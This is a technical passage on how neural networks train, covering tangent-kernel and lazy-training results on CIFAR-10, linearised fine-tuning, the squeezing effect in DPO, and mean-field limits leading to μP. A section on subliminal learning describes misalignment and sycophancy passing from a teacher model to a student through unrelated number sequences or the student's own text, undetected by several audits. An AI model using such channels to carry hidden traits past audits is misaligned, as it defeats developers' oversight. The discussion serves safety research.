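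For one hidden layer of $m$ neurons whose summed output is multiplied by $\alpha(m)$, Chizat and colleagues bound the left-hand side by a constant times $m^{-1/2} + 1/(m\,\alpha(m))$. With $\alpha(m)=1/\sqrt m$, both terms vanish as the network widens, so laziness is unavoidable. With $\alpha(m)=1/m$, the second term stays at 1 and the neurons can keep moving, which leads to the mean-field limit. The frozen features therefore result from how theorists chose to take the limit. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues is correct, but it does not imply that wide networks are lazy under every scaling.

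### The contest on CIFAR-10

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested whether real networks were lazy by running experiments on CIFAR-10, the collection of small images that Zhang and colleagues had used. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small by current standards and none of them handled language.

Arora and colleagues found a way to compute the exact tangent kernel of a convolutional network, one that applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They compared kernels with trained networks of the same design, switching off data augmentation and other practical aids. "Pooling" means that the network averages each feature over the whole image before the last layer. The figures are test accuracies:

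| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97% | 64.47% | 63.81% | 70.47% |
| 4 | 60.20% | 65.52% | 80.93% | 75.93% |
| 6 | 64.11% | 66.03% | 83.75% | 76.73% |
| 11 | 69.48% | 65.90% | 82.92% | 77.43% |
| 21 | 75.57% | 64.09% | 83.30% | 77.08% |

In 2019, a fixed kernel reached 77% accuracy, about ten points better than earlier ones. The kernels were more accurate than the networks at three layers, although the network without pooling never fully fitted its training data at that depth. Deep networks outperformed the kernels, whose accuracy improved little beyond four layers. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of the lazy regime probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

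Chizat and colleagues reported a much larger gap. They widened two standard networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and trained each twice, once in the usual way and once in the lazy regime, with its output multiplied by ten million. VGG-11 scored 89.7% with usual training and 61.7% in the lazy regime, and ResNet-18 scored 91.0% and 56.7%. The lazy networks also did much worse than other methods with features fixed in advance, which had reached 82% to 84%.

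Part of this gap, however, arose because the lazy networks were undertrained. They reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy even on their *training* images, because some of their eigenvalues were so small that finishing training would have taken far too long. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with a linearised network with pooling, which stayed below 90% training accuracy after more than ten million steps and reached about 70% on new images, less than the exact kernel. They traced the slow training to pooling, which widens the spread of eigenvalues by a factor of 1,024, the number of pixels in an image. The comparison with exact kernels is fairer, and it suggests that freezing the features does lower accuracy, but by less than this gap.

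Improved kernels narrowed the gap further. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) added a form of local averaging and mirror-image copies of the training images, and reached 89% accuracy, matching the published figure for AlexNet. Its best kernel was of Neal's type, which corresponds to training only the last layer. Lee and colleagues likewise found that Neal's kernel usually beat the tangent kernel. This is a problem for the tangent kernel as an explanation of deep learning, because the part it adds to Neal's kernel is supposed to represent the training of every layer but the last.

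Lee and colleagues ran the most systematic of these comparisons and found that the better method depended on the architecture. Kernels outperformed fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. Much of that advantage came from the networks' random starting weights, which add error to any single network, and averaging several trained networks closed the gap. Convolutional networks with pooling outperformed the corresponding kernels, and averaging increased the networks' lead.

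Lee and colleagues also identified two practices, often combined in real training, that break the match with the kernel even in wide networks. A learning rate above a critical value drives the network out of the sharply curved region where it starts, so the linear approximation fails. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas ridge regularisation with the tangent kernel pulls them towards their initial values.

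*Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (2021) reports an exception, in which a kernel built from only two convolutional layers reached 87.9% and the corresponding trained network reached at most about 83%. Together with the three-layer rows in the table, this suggests that learned features help most in deep networks, where later layers can build on what earlier ones have learned.

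## Linear approximations of fine-tuning: hallucination, preference training and subliminal learning

The networks in the CIFAR-10 comparisons started from random weights, so a linear approximation had to account for everything they learned. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a much smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. A pretrained model can often almost do the new task already, so its weights need to change only a little.

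In the two-weight network $f=abx$, the linear approximation is much more accurate for fine-tuning than for the initial training. When training takes the network from $a=b=0.1$ to a slope of 1, the linear approximation at the starting weights captures only 18% of the change in slope. Fine-tuning from a slope of 1 to 1.1 raises the tangent kernel by only 10%, and the linear approximation at $(1,1)$ captures 98% of the change in slope.

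Frozen features are also much less of a problem when the network is linearised at its pretrained weights. The features are the network's gradients at those weights, so they contain whatever it learned in pretraining.

### A test on fourteen tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words and is now very dated. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class, and compared it with kernel regression on the gradients at the pretrained weights. These are some of their accuracies, in percent:

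| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 | Kernel, 16 | Fine-tuned, 64 | Kernel, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0 | 88.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Topic of news stories (AG News) | 84.2 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 59.2 | 53.0 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3 | 56.0 | 93.2 | 77.8 |

How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended heavily on how Malladi and colleagues posed the task. To classify a film review, we can attach a new output layer to the model, or we can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". With a new layer, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap was 3 points with a prompt. Their theorem suggests why. It assumes that the pretrained model's error on the prompted task, before any fine-tuning, vanishes as the model becomes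 infinitely wide. Fine-tuning then has almost nothing left to correct, and the features stay fixed. The TREC prompt was just a colon, which gives the model little idea of what to do.

By Malladi and colleagues' criteria, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks and training was close to linear on 8. The criteria were generous, though. The linearised model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel counted as fixed if the average relative change in its entries was below 2, so a kernel that doubled would pass. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

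Similar accuracy is also weaker evidence of linear fine-tuning than it seems. On AG News, the kernel was nearly as accurate as a model fine-tuned with Adam, the usual variant of gradient descent for language models, but the fine-tuning was not linear. Malladi and colleagues suspect that the best learning rate was too large for the linear approximation to hold.

Later researchers have mostly used the approximation without repeating this test. For example, *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) uses kernel regression at the pretrained weights as a substitute for fine-tuning when estimating which training examples affect a prediction. But fine-tuning a chatbot to write whole answers is much harder than fine-tuning a model to choose between a few labels, and the assumption of a fixed kernel may not hold. Approximating one training step at a time is safer.

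### How learning one answer changes another

At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $\pi_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose we take one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on an example $x_u$ whose correct token is $y_u$. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write the effect on the model's predictions for another example $x_o$ as

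$$\Delta\log\pi(x_o) = -\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u) + O(\eta^2).$$

The factor $G = \pi(x_u)-e_{y_u}$ is the model's error on the training example, where $e_{y_u}$ is a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. $K = \nabla z(x_o)\,\nabla z(x_u)^\top$ is the tangent kernel at the current weights, and it turns this error into a change in the logits at $x_o$. $A = I-\mathbf 1\pi(x_o)^\top$ subtracts the probability-weighted average change from each logit's change, because the probabilities must still add up to 1.

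In a network that classifies handwritten digits, a training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability the network assigns to "4" for pictures of a 9, because the two digits look alike and $K$ is large. For longer texts, Ren and Sutherland add up the contributions of all tokens in the training answer. $K$ then compares questions together with partial answers, so we can also study how learning one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same question.

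### Answers that belong to other questions

Suppose a model can give $N$ answers, all equally likely at first, and we train it to answer question A with $a$ and question B with $b$. Let $K$ be the identity matrix within a question and $\kappa$ times the identity between the two. After one step on both examples, the log-probability of giving $b$ as the answer to question A changes by

$$\eta\left(\kappa\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)-\frac1N\right).$$

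The step on question B raises $b$ for both questions, while the step on question A lowers every answer except $a$. Together, they make the wrong answer $b$ more likely on question A if the similarity between the questions, $\kappa$, exceeds $1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible answers. With four possible answers, the similarity must exceed a third, but with 1,001 it only has to exceed 0.1%. A language model can write very many answers, so even slight similarity between questions can make it more likely to give the answer to one when asked the other. With enough training, the model would learn to distinguish the two questions, but stopping fine-tuning early leaves some of the error.

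Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in six Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from public collections of chatbot answers. For 500 of the questions, they regularly measured the average log-probability of many possible responses, including ones the model never saw in training.

In one such run, the log-probability of the correct answer rose from about −130 to −90. The log-probabilities of its paraphrases and of unrelated answers from the test set rose slightly at first and then fell. Early on, training on similar text raised them more than the general downward pressure lowered them, but this upward effect weakened as the training error shrank. Scrambled sentences, which resemble nothing in the training data, became less likely from the start. Answers to other training questions became more likely throughout,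 though their log-probabilities rose more slowly than that of the correct answer.

This could explain one form of hallucination, in which a model answers a question with material it learned for another question. It fits the finding by Zorik Gekhman and co-workers that fine-tuning on new facts can make models hallucinate more. But Ren and Sutherland call their explanation hypothetical. They measured the log-probabilities of whole responses, not how often the models fabricated an answer, and a response whose log-probability rises from −150 to −130 is still extremely unlikely to appear word for word.

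### Why preferred answers lose probability

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Its loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down. Several groups have nevertheless found that the probabilities of *both* answers fall.

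The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 10, the loss decreases. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a general weakness of losses that specify only a margin between good and bad answers. This does not explain where the lost probability goes.

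Ren and Sutherland's answer is what they call the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one token by a gradient step raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The model's favourite therefore gains most, and once the probabilities are made to add up to 1 again, it may be the only token that gains. For four possible tokens, we can calculate the changes in log-probability for a small step, in units of the step size:

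| Current probability | Pushing down the 1% token | Pushing down the 80% token |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.15 | −0.06 |
| 15% | −0.50 | +0.29 |
| 4% | −0.61 | +0.18 |
| 1% | −1.64 | +0.15 |

Pushing down an unlikely token also lowers the 15% token, which might be a good answer, whereas pushing down the most likely token raises all the others. This matters because DPO often uses answers written by people or by other models, to which the model being trained may assign low probability. It may also be why DPO tends to work better on answers sampled from the model itself.

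The table leaves out the upward push on the preferred answer, which is a significant omission. For one-token answers to the same question, the two errors are $\pi-e_{y^+}$ and $\pi-e_{y^-}$. DPO subtracts one from the other, so $\pi$ cancels. If $K$ is a multiple of the identity, the preferred answer always gains probability. Its fall must therefore depend on similarities between different tokens, or on the pushes acting at different points in longer answers, where the $\pi$ terms no longer cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated in real training and leave the detailed analysis to future work.

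Ren and Sutherland tracked the token with the highest probability under the model at each position. Over eight epochs of DPO (eight passes through the data), the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63, while the log-probability of the other responses they tracked fell. DPO made the tokens that were already most likely even more likely, and these are not necessarily the ones people prefer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this may be why models sometimes start repeating phrases after long DPO training.

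The calculation also led them to an odd-looking remedy, which was to train the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones *before* DPO. The rejected answers are then no longer so unlikely when DPO pushes them down. Ren and Sutherland asked ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained in the usual way:

| Epochs of DPO | Wins according to ChatGPT | Wins according to Claude 3 |
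|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Training on the bad answers before DPO made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO, as expected. The size of the gain differs between the two judges, but the result is still good evidence that the theory can guide an intervention, because few engineers would otherwise have thought of this remedy.

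Other researchers have since extended the analysis. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* traces squeezing to directions of high curvature. It reports that a training method that counteracts squeezing gave better results on three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that handle both images and text. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the decomposition to study models that refuse harmless requests, but considers only the first token of each answer to keep the problem manageable.

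### A trait hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and co-workers reported a stranger effect of fine-tuning, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student model then trains on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and co-workers found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and demonstrated it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

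Cloud and co-workers also proved a theorem about it, which takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training moves it to $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\,\|f(x;\theta)-f(x;\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta)\|^2.$$

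Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $\varepsilon J\Delta$. One gradient step therefore moves the student's weights by

$$\delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_x[J^\top J]\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb E_x\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

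The student never moves away from the teacher. It moves at right angles to $\Delta$ only if training had no first-order effect on the teacher's outputs for these inputs. The inputs can be numbers or random noise, because the derivation does not depend on their meaning.

If the teacher acquired its trait in one gradient step, $\Delta$ is the direction in which the loss for that trait falls fastest. To first order, moving the student along $\delta$ then lowers this loss or leaves it unchanged. If the teacher trained for many steps, this is no longer guaranteed, because a small move towards the teacher's weights may not strengthen every trait the teacher has.

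For example, take a network with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, all starting at 1, and two outputs, a trait $abx$ and a harmless output $acx$. We train the teacher on the trait for one step, towards a slope of 2 with learning rate 0.1. This gives $a=b=1.1$, which raises the trait's slope to 1.21 and, as a side effect, the harmless slope to 1.1. We then train a student with the same starting weights on the teacher's harmless output. One step with learning rate 0.5 gives $a=c=1.05$, so the student's trait slope rises from 1 to 1.05 even though we never trained it on the trait.

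The proof requires the student and teacher to share a starting point. If the student starts from $b=-1$ instead, its harmless output is the same as before, but the same step moves its trait slope from −1 to −1.05, further from the teacher's 1.21.

The theorem holds for squared error and also when the student matches the teacher's probabilities using cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. With cross-entropy, $J^\top J$ becomes $J^\top HJ$, where $H$ has no negative eigenvalues. Training on text sampled from the teacher gives the same update on average, with added noise. But if developers filter the text first, the samples no longer follow the teacher's distribution, so the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

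### From possible transfer to predicted transfer

The theorem gives the sign of $\delta\cdot\Delta$, but not how strongly the student will acquire the trait. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tried to predict that strength before training the student, using the cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and $\Delta$. In the three-weight example, this cosine is 0.5.

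Madl used an experiment designed by Cloud and co-workers. A small teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits and has extra outputs that play no part in its training. A student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and learns only to match these extra outputs on images of noise, yet it classifies digits well above chance. The cosine predicted how well students would do, with a rank correlation of about 0.95, and the first-order approximation was within 1% of the measured value. This is a real prediction from the theory, but the network is tiny and the calculation requires access to the teacher's weights.

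Madl found that a trait could pass from teacher to student in a different way in language models. Madl removed the name of a commercial entity from the training loss, so the student never learned directly from the teacher's probability for that name. The student's probability for it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its original value. The transfer happened through tokens whose rows in the model's output matrix point in similar directions to the name's row. When Madl made the name's row perpendicular to those rows, the transfer collapsed, whereas random edits of the same size had no such effect.

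This kind of transfer did not require teacher and student to share their starting weights. This result is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for transfer. It also means that subliminal learning has more than one cause, so checking whether two models have a common origin would not catch every case.

### Teachers that share the student's weights

The cat experiment doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the teacher gets its trait from a prompt and has the same weights as the student, so $\Delta=0$. To apply the argument, we have to assume that some small change in the weights would have nearly the same effect as the prompt.

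One recent account of subliminal learning treats the prompt as a steering vector, a change to the network's internal activity that produces the trait, and proposes that the student learns to reproduce this vector. Another relies on log-linearity, meaning that the log-probability of a response $r$ to an input $p$ under a system prompt $s$ is approximately an inner product, $\psi(s)\cdot\phi(p,r)$. Changing the system prompt then shifts the log-probabilities of all responses in a coordinated way, including those unrelated to the trait.

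Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, build on log-linearity. For each number sequence, they calculate a preference gap $G$, the difference between its log-probability under the cat prompt and under neutral prompts. Sequences written under the cat prompt have a positive gap on average, since that average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Let $d$ be the difference between $\psi$ for the cat prompt and $\psi$ for neutral prompts. One training step moves the student along $d$ by approximately

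$$\eta\,(\gamma G+\rho), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\|J^\top d\|^2}{\|d\|^2}\ge 0,$$

where $J$ now contains the derivatives of the student's own $\psi$ with respect to its weights, and $\rho$ is the effect of everything in the sequence unrelated to the gap. This is the same algebra as in Cloud and co-workers' theorem, applied to a direction in the model's representation of prompts instead of in its weights. The accounts are therefore less opposed than they first appear.

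For individual sequences, the gap correlated only weakly with the effect of one training step (0.05 to 0.27 in Qwen and Llama models). Liu and colleagues then sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. A group's average gap correlated with the student's total drift at 0.77 to 0.85. They take this as evidence that a weak signal accumulates. That is plausible, but averaging over a group also removes noise, so the correlation across ten groups would probably be higher than across 1,000 sequences even if the signal did not accumulate.

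Their intervention is more convincing. They added a penalty that applies when the student drifts too far along $d$ in either direction. In an experiment with a malicious teacher, this cut the share of misaligned responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. Calculating $d$ requires a prompt that expresses the trait, so the method can only prevent the transfer of traits that someone already suspects.

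Liu and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the whole effect to this method. The first-order argument gives no obvious reason to expect the effect to depend on LoRA. Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA with a large enough rank leaves the kernel almost unchanged when fine-tuning is linear. Transfer also occurs without LoRA in the small digit network. For language models, though, experiments that use only LoRA can't show whether the effect depends on it.

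### Transfer through the student's own text

Keeping the teacher's text away from the student is the obvious precaution, but it did not stop misalignment from transferring in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies the probabilities of the tokens the student chose. Fine-tuning on harmful answers had first moved the teachers' weights away from the shared starting point. Misalignment transferred more strongly than under ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text, and about as strongly as when the student matched the teacher's full probabilities on that text.

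The first-order argument predicts that on-policy transfer is possible, because near the shared starting point the student's average update again has the form of $\Delta$ multiplied by a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. But the argument gives nearly the same average first step for all three methods, so it doesn't explain why ordinary fine-tuning transferred less. Sampling noise, or differences that build up over later steps, might explain the difference.

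Askin and colleagues also kept the teacher fixed and changed the training data, for instance to mathematics problems. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined which tasks and subjects the misalignment affected most. The formula has a similar division, since the data determine $J$ and the teacher determines $\Delta$. However, $J$ affects the direction of the student's update as well as its size, so the formula does not guarantee as clean a separation as the experiment found.

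Reading the training data is not an adequate safety check for developers. Madl's entity names still transferred to the student after they were removed from the loss. A scan of the finished model for tokens with unusually high probability can find that kind of transfer. But when the trait was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, there was no single token to look for. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect when the words that signal agreement or correction were removed from the loss, and none of the four audits that Madl tried on two families of models detected the transfer. Checking the teacher is therefore at least as important as checking its data.

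### Kernel theory or an ordinary Taylor expansion?

Most of these results need very little kernel theory. Ren and Sutherland prove their formula with a first-order Taylor expansion at the model's current weights and the chain rule. They don't assume that the network is wide, that its starting weights were random, or that $K$ stays constant. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, recalls that Sutherland introduced the tangent kernel into their earlier work, which made the decomposition better founded and easier to interpret. The kernel gave them a precise notion of similarity, but they did not need Jacot and colleagues' theorem about its infinite-width limit.

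Cloud and co-workers' theorem uses even less kernel theory. The matrix $J^\top J$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix $JJ^\top$, but the only property of $J^\top J$ the theorem needs is that $\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2$ is non-negative, which is true for any matrix $J$.

Adding up many steps requires an assumption about the kernel. Ren and Sutherland assume only that an example's *relative* influence on other examples stays fairly stable. In their digit network, the size of the kernel changed considerably during training, but after the first 30 or so epochs the ranking of which digits influenced which was fairly steady. Calculating the kernel for a language model would have taken too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size and found it fairly stable too. This is a weak check, because they computed the bound from the observed changes in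 probability that the formula is supposed to explain.

Malladi and colleagues use kernel theory in the full sense, predicting the result of a whole training run from the gradients at its start. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this may be hard for larger models. Their first-order calculation reproduced the measured correlations for a single step almost exactly, for example 0.182 against 0.183 for the malicious teacher in Qwen. But when they repeated the measurement every five steps, the relation between a sequence's preference gap and its effect sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened.

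## Mean-field limits and the transfer of training settings across model sizes

The tangent kernel gives an exact account of training only while a network's features stay fixed. Theorists borrowed a method for describing features that change from the physics of gases and plasmas, which contain too many particles to track individually.

### From particles to a density

In 1938 Anatoly Vlasov proposed an equation for plasma, a gas of charged particles. Every particle acts on every other, but each push is weak, so a particle responds mainly to the average field of all the rest. Vlasov's equation describes how the density of the particles changes under the field that this density creates. In 1966 Henry McKean studied a random version, in which a particle's motion depends on the probability distribution of its own position. As the number of particles grows, the particles in any small group become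 almost independent of one another, a result called "propagation of chaos".

Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto gave a geometric reading of a related equation in 1998. The Fokker–Planck equation describes particles that drift downhill in a potential while noise jostles them. Jordan and his co-authors showed that the density of these particles follows the path of steepest descent on a free energy. Steepest descent needs a notion of distance, and they used the Wasserstein distance $W$, whose square is the smallest average squared distance that mass has to travel to turn one distribution into another. Over a short time $\tau$, the density $\rho$ moves to the distribution $\rho'$ that minimises

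$$F(\rho') + \frac{1}{2\tau}W(\rho',\rho)^2,$$

where $F$ is the free energy. Mass has to travel through the space in between. It cannot disappear from one place and reappear in another, and for neural networks this turns out to be the main difficulty.

### Neurons as particles

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and write its output as an average:

$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \phi(x;\theta_j).$$

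Here $\theta_j$ lists all the weights of neuron $j$, both incoming and outgoing, and $\phi$ is that neuron's contribution. The order of the neurons makes no difference, so the network depends only on how its neurons are distributed in the space of possible weights. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, expand the squared error to make the connection with physics explicit. Half the average squared error is

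$$\text{constant} + \frac1m\sum_j V(\theta_j) + \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i,j}U(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

with $V(\theta) = -\mathbb E[y\,\phi(x;\theta)]$ and $U(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb E[\phi(x;\theta)\,\phi(x;\theta')]$. The term $V$ acts like an external field that draws neurons towards weights whose output correlates with the correct answer. The term $U$ is an interaction between pairs, and it pushes apart neurons that do the same job.

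Now let $m$ go to infinity and replace the list of neurons with a distribution $\rho$. With small steps and a learning rate proportional to $m$, every neuron moves down the gradient of the same potential, and the distribution obeys

$$\partial_t\rho = \nabla\cdot\big(\rho\,\nabla\Psi\big), \qquad \Psi(\theta;\rho) = V(\theta)+\int U(\theta,\theta')\,\rho(d\theta').$$

This is a McKean–Vlasov equation because $\Psi$ depends on $\rho$. It also describes steepest descent on the loss under the Wasserstein distance.

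For a wide version of the two-weight network, with $\phi = abx$, true slope 1 and inputs of mean square 1, the potential is $\Psi = -(1-s)\,ab$, where $s$ is the average of $ab$ over all neurons and therefore the network's slope. Each neuron then moves according to

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-s)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (1-s)\,a.$$

The neurons influence one another only through the single number $s$.

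The loss is a convex function of $\rho$, so training would never get stuck if it could move mass freely. But gradient descent moves neurons continuously, so it can get stuck. Suppose every neuron starts on the line $b=-a$. The equations keep them all on that line, where $ab$ is never positive, so the slope rises to 0 and stops there. Moving half the neurons to the line $b=a$ would improve the network, but gradient descent cannot make that jump.

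### What the theorems of 2018 prove

Several groups derived this limit independently in 2018. Mei and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent on a finite network stays close to the solution of the equation. They assume that training never uses an example twice, that the neurons' outputs and the correct answers are bounded, and that the gradients involved are bounded and vary smoothly. If the step size is small enough, and if we ignore logarithms, the error after training time $T$ is at most about

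$$C\,e^{CT}\sqrt{D/m},$$

where $D$ is the number of weights per neuron and $C$ is a constant. The width has to be large compared with $D$, which is a mild requirement. The exponential is a more serious problem. If $C=1$, extending training from $T=1$ to $T=5$ multiplies the width that the guarantee requires by $e^8$, or about 3,000.

The equation was much more accurate in experiments than the bound suggests. In one experiment, Mei and colleagues drew inputs with 320 coordinates from two classes that had the same mean and differed only in their spread along 60 directions. The network had to learn those directions, which a fixed kernel cannot do. The network used 800 ReLU neurons, which the theorem does not cover because their outputs are unbounded. The equation still closely matched the measured error, including long plateaus when the network seemed to have stopped learning.

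The equation also predicted a failure. Mei and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an activation function that first falls and then rises, and trained the same network from starting weights of two different sizes. One run reached a low error and the other got stuck at a high one. In both runs, the measured error followed the curve they had calculated. By the tests given at the start, this is a derivation and a prediction, and it also shows how to avoid getting stuck.

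Mei and colleagues guarantee a good outcome in general by adding a penalty on large weights and noise at every step, which spreads the neurons out. The distribution then converges to the unique minimum of a free energy, where the loss is nearly the best achievable if the noise is small enough. The time this takes does not depend on the width, but their proof suggests that it can grow exponentially with $D$. Since the required width grows exponentially with time, the guarantee may need a width doubly exponential in $D$.

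*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) does not need the noise. It assumes a convex loss and a homogeneity property, for instance that doubling a neuron's outgoing weight doubles its contribution. It also requires the starting distribution to be spread out enough to cover every direction, so the distribution cannot lie entirely on the line $b=-a$. Under these conditions and some technical ones, *if* the distribution converges, it converges to a global minimum. Roughly, whenever the loss could still improve, adding a neuron in some direction would reduce it. A well-spread distribution already has a little mass near that direction, and homogeneity makes this mass grow.

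The theorem gives no convergence rate and no sufficient width, and it does not prove that the distribution converges. Chizat and Bach call it a consistency principle. Their small experiments suggest that modest widths can be enough. On data generated by a four-neuron network, training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100. They also tried fixing the neurons' incoming weights on a grid and training only the outgoing ones. That problem is convex and easy to solve, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

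### Two output scalings at width 10,000

Chizat and colleagues showed in their study of lazy training that multiplying the sum over $m$ neurons by $1/\sqrt m$ freezes the features, while the mean-field factor of $1/m$ lets them change. With 10,000 neurons, the factors are 0.01 and 0.0001.

Suppose the slope has to rise from 0 to 1 in a network of $m = 10{,}000$ neurons. With $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the sum of the products $a_jb_j$ must grow by 100, an average of 0.01 per neuron. With $1/m$ scaling, it must grow by 10,000, an average of 1 per neuron, so the neurons have to change substantially.

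We can solve the equations exactly if the starting values of $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. The table follows a neuron that starts at $a=1$, $b=0$. Its hidden feature is $bx$, which starts at zero for every input.

| Width | Factor | Neuron after training | Growth of the tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1/\sqrt m$ | (1.00, 0.05) | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | $1/\sqrt m$ | (1.00, 0.005) | 0.005% |
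| 100 | $1/m$ | (1.10, 0.46) | 41% |
| 10,000 | $1/m$ | (1.10, 0.46) | 41% |

Raising the learning rate does not produce feature learning under the $1/\sqrt m$ factor, because the output would overshoot its target long before the neurons moved far. Under the $1/m$ factor, the output starts close to zero and each neuron's gradient is very small, so the learning rate must grow in proportion to the width.

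Training in which features move like this is called the feature-learning regime, or the rich regime. The last two rows of the table are identical, a property developers later exploited. If a narrow network and a wide one train in the same way, experiments on the narrow one can show how to train the wide one.

### From one hidden layer to many

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended the analysis to deep networks. They considered every scheme in which three quantities in each layer scale as powers of the width: a constant that multiplies the weights, the size of the random starting weights, and the learning rate. Some of these schemes make the network's values diverge as it widens, and others leave it unable to learn. According to Simon and colleagues, every remaining scheme leads to a limit in which the features either stay fixed, as in kernel theory, or change during training. Only one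 scheme lets every layer's features change as much as possible without diverging, and Yang and Hu named it the maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

The rules of μP come from comparing how a neuron's starting weights and its training updates add up across its inputs. Suppose a neuron inside a deep network receives 1,000 inputs, each of size about 1. Its starting weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. Their signs are random, so most contributions cancel and the total is about 1. Adam's updates change each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, and their signs make the changes reinforce one another. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one step therefore changes the neuron's total by about $1{,}000\times0.0001 = 0.1$.

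If the network is ten times wider, the same learning rate changes the total by about 1, as much as the starting value. Dividing the learning rate by ten corrects this. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) gives the general rule for these layers, a learning rate inversely proportional to width, and credits Yang and Littwin (2023) with extending the theory to Adam.

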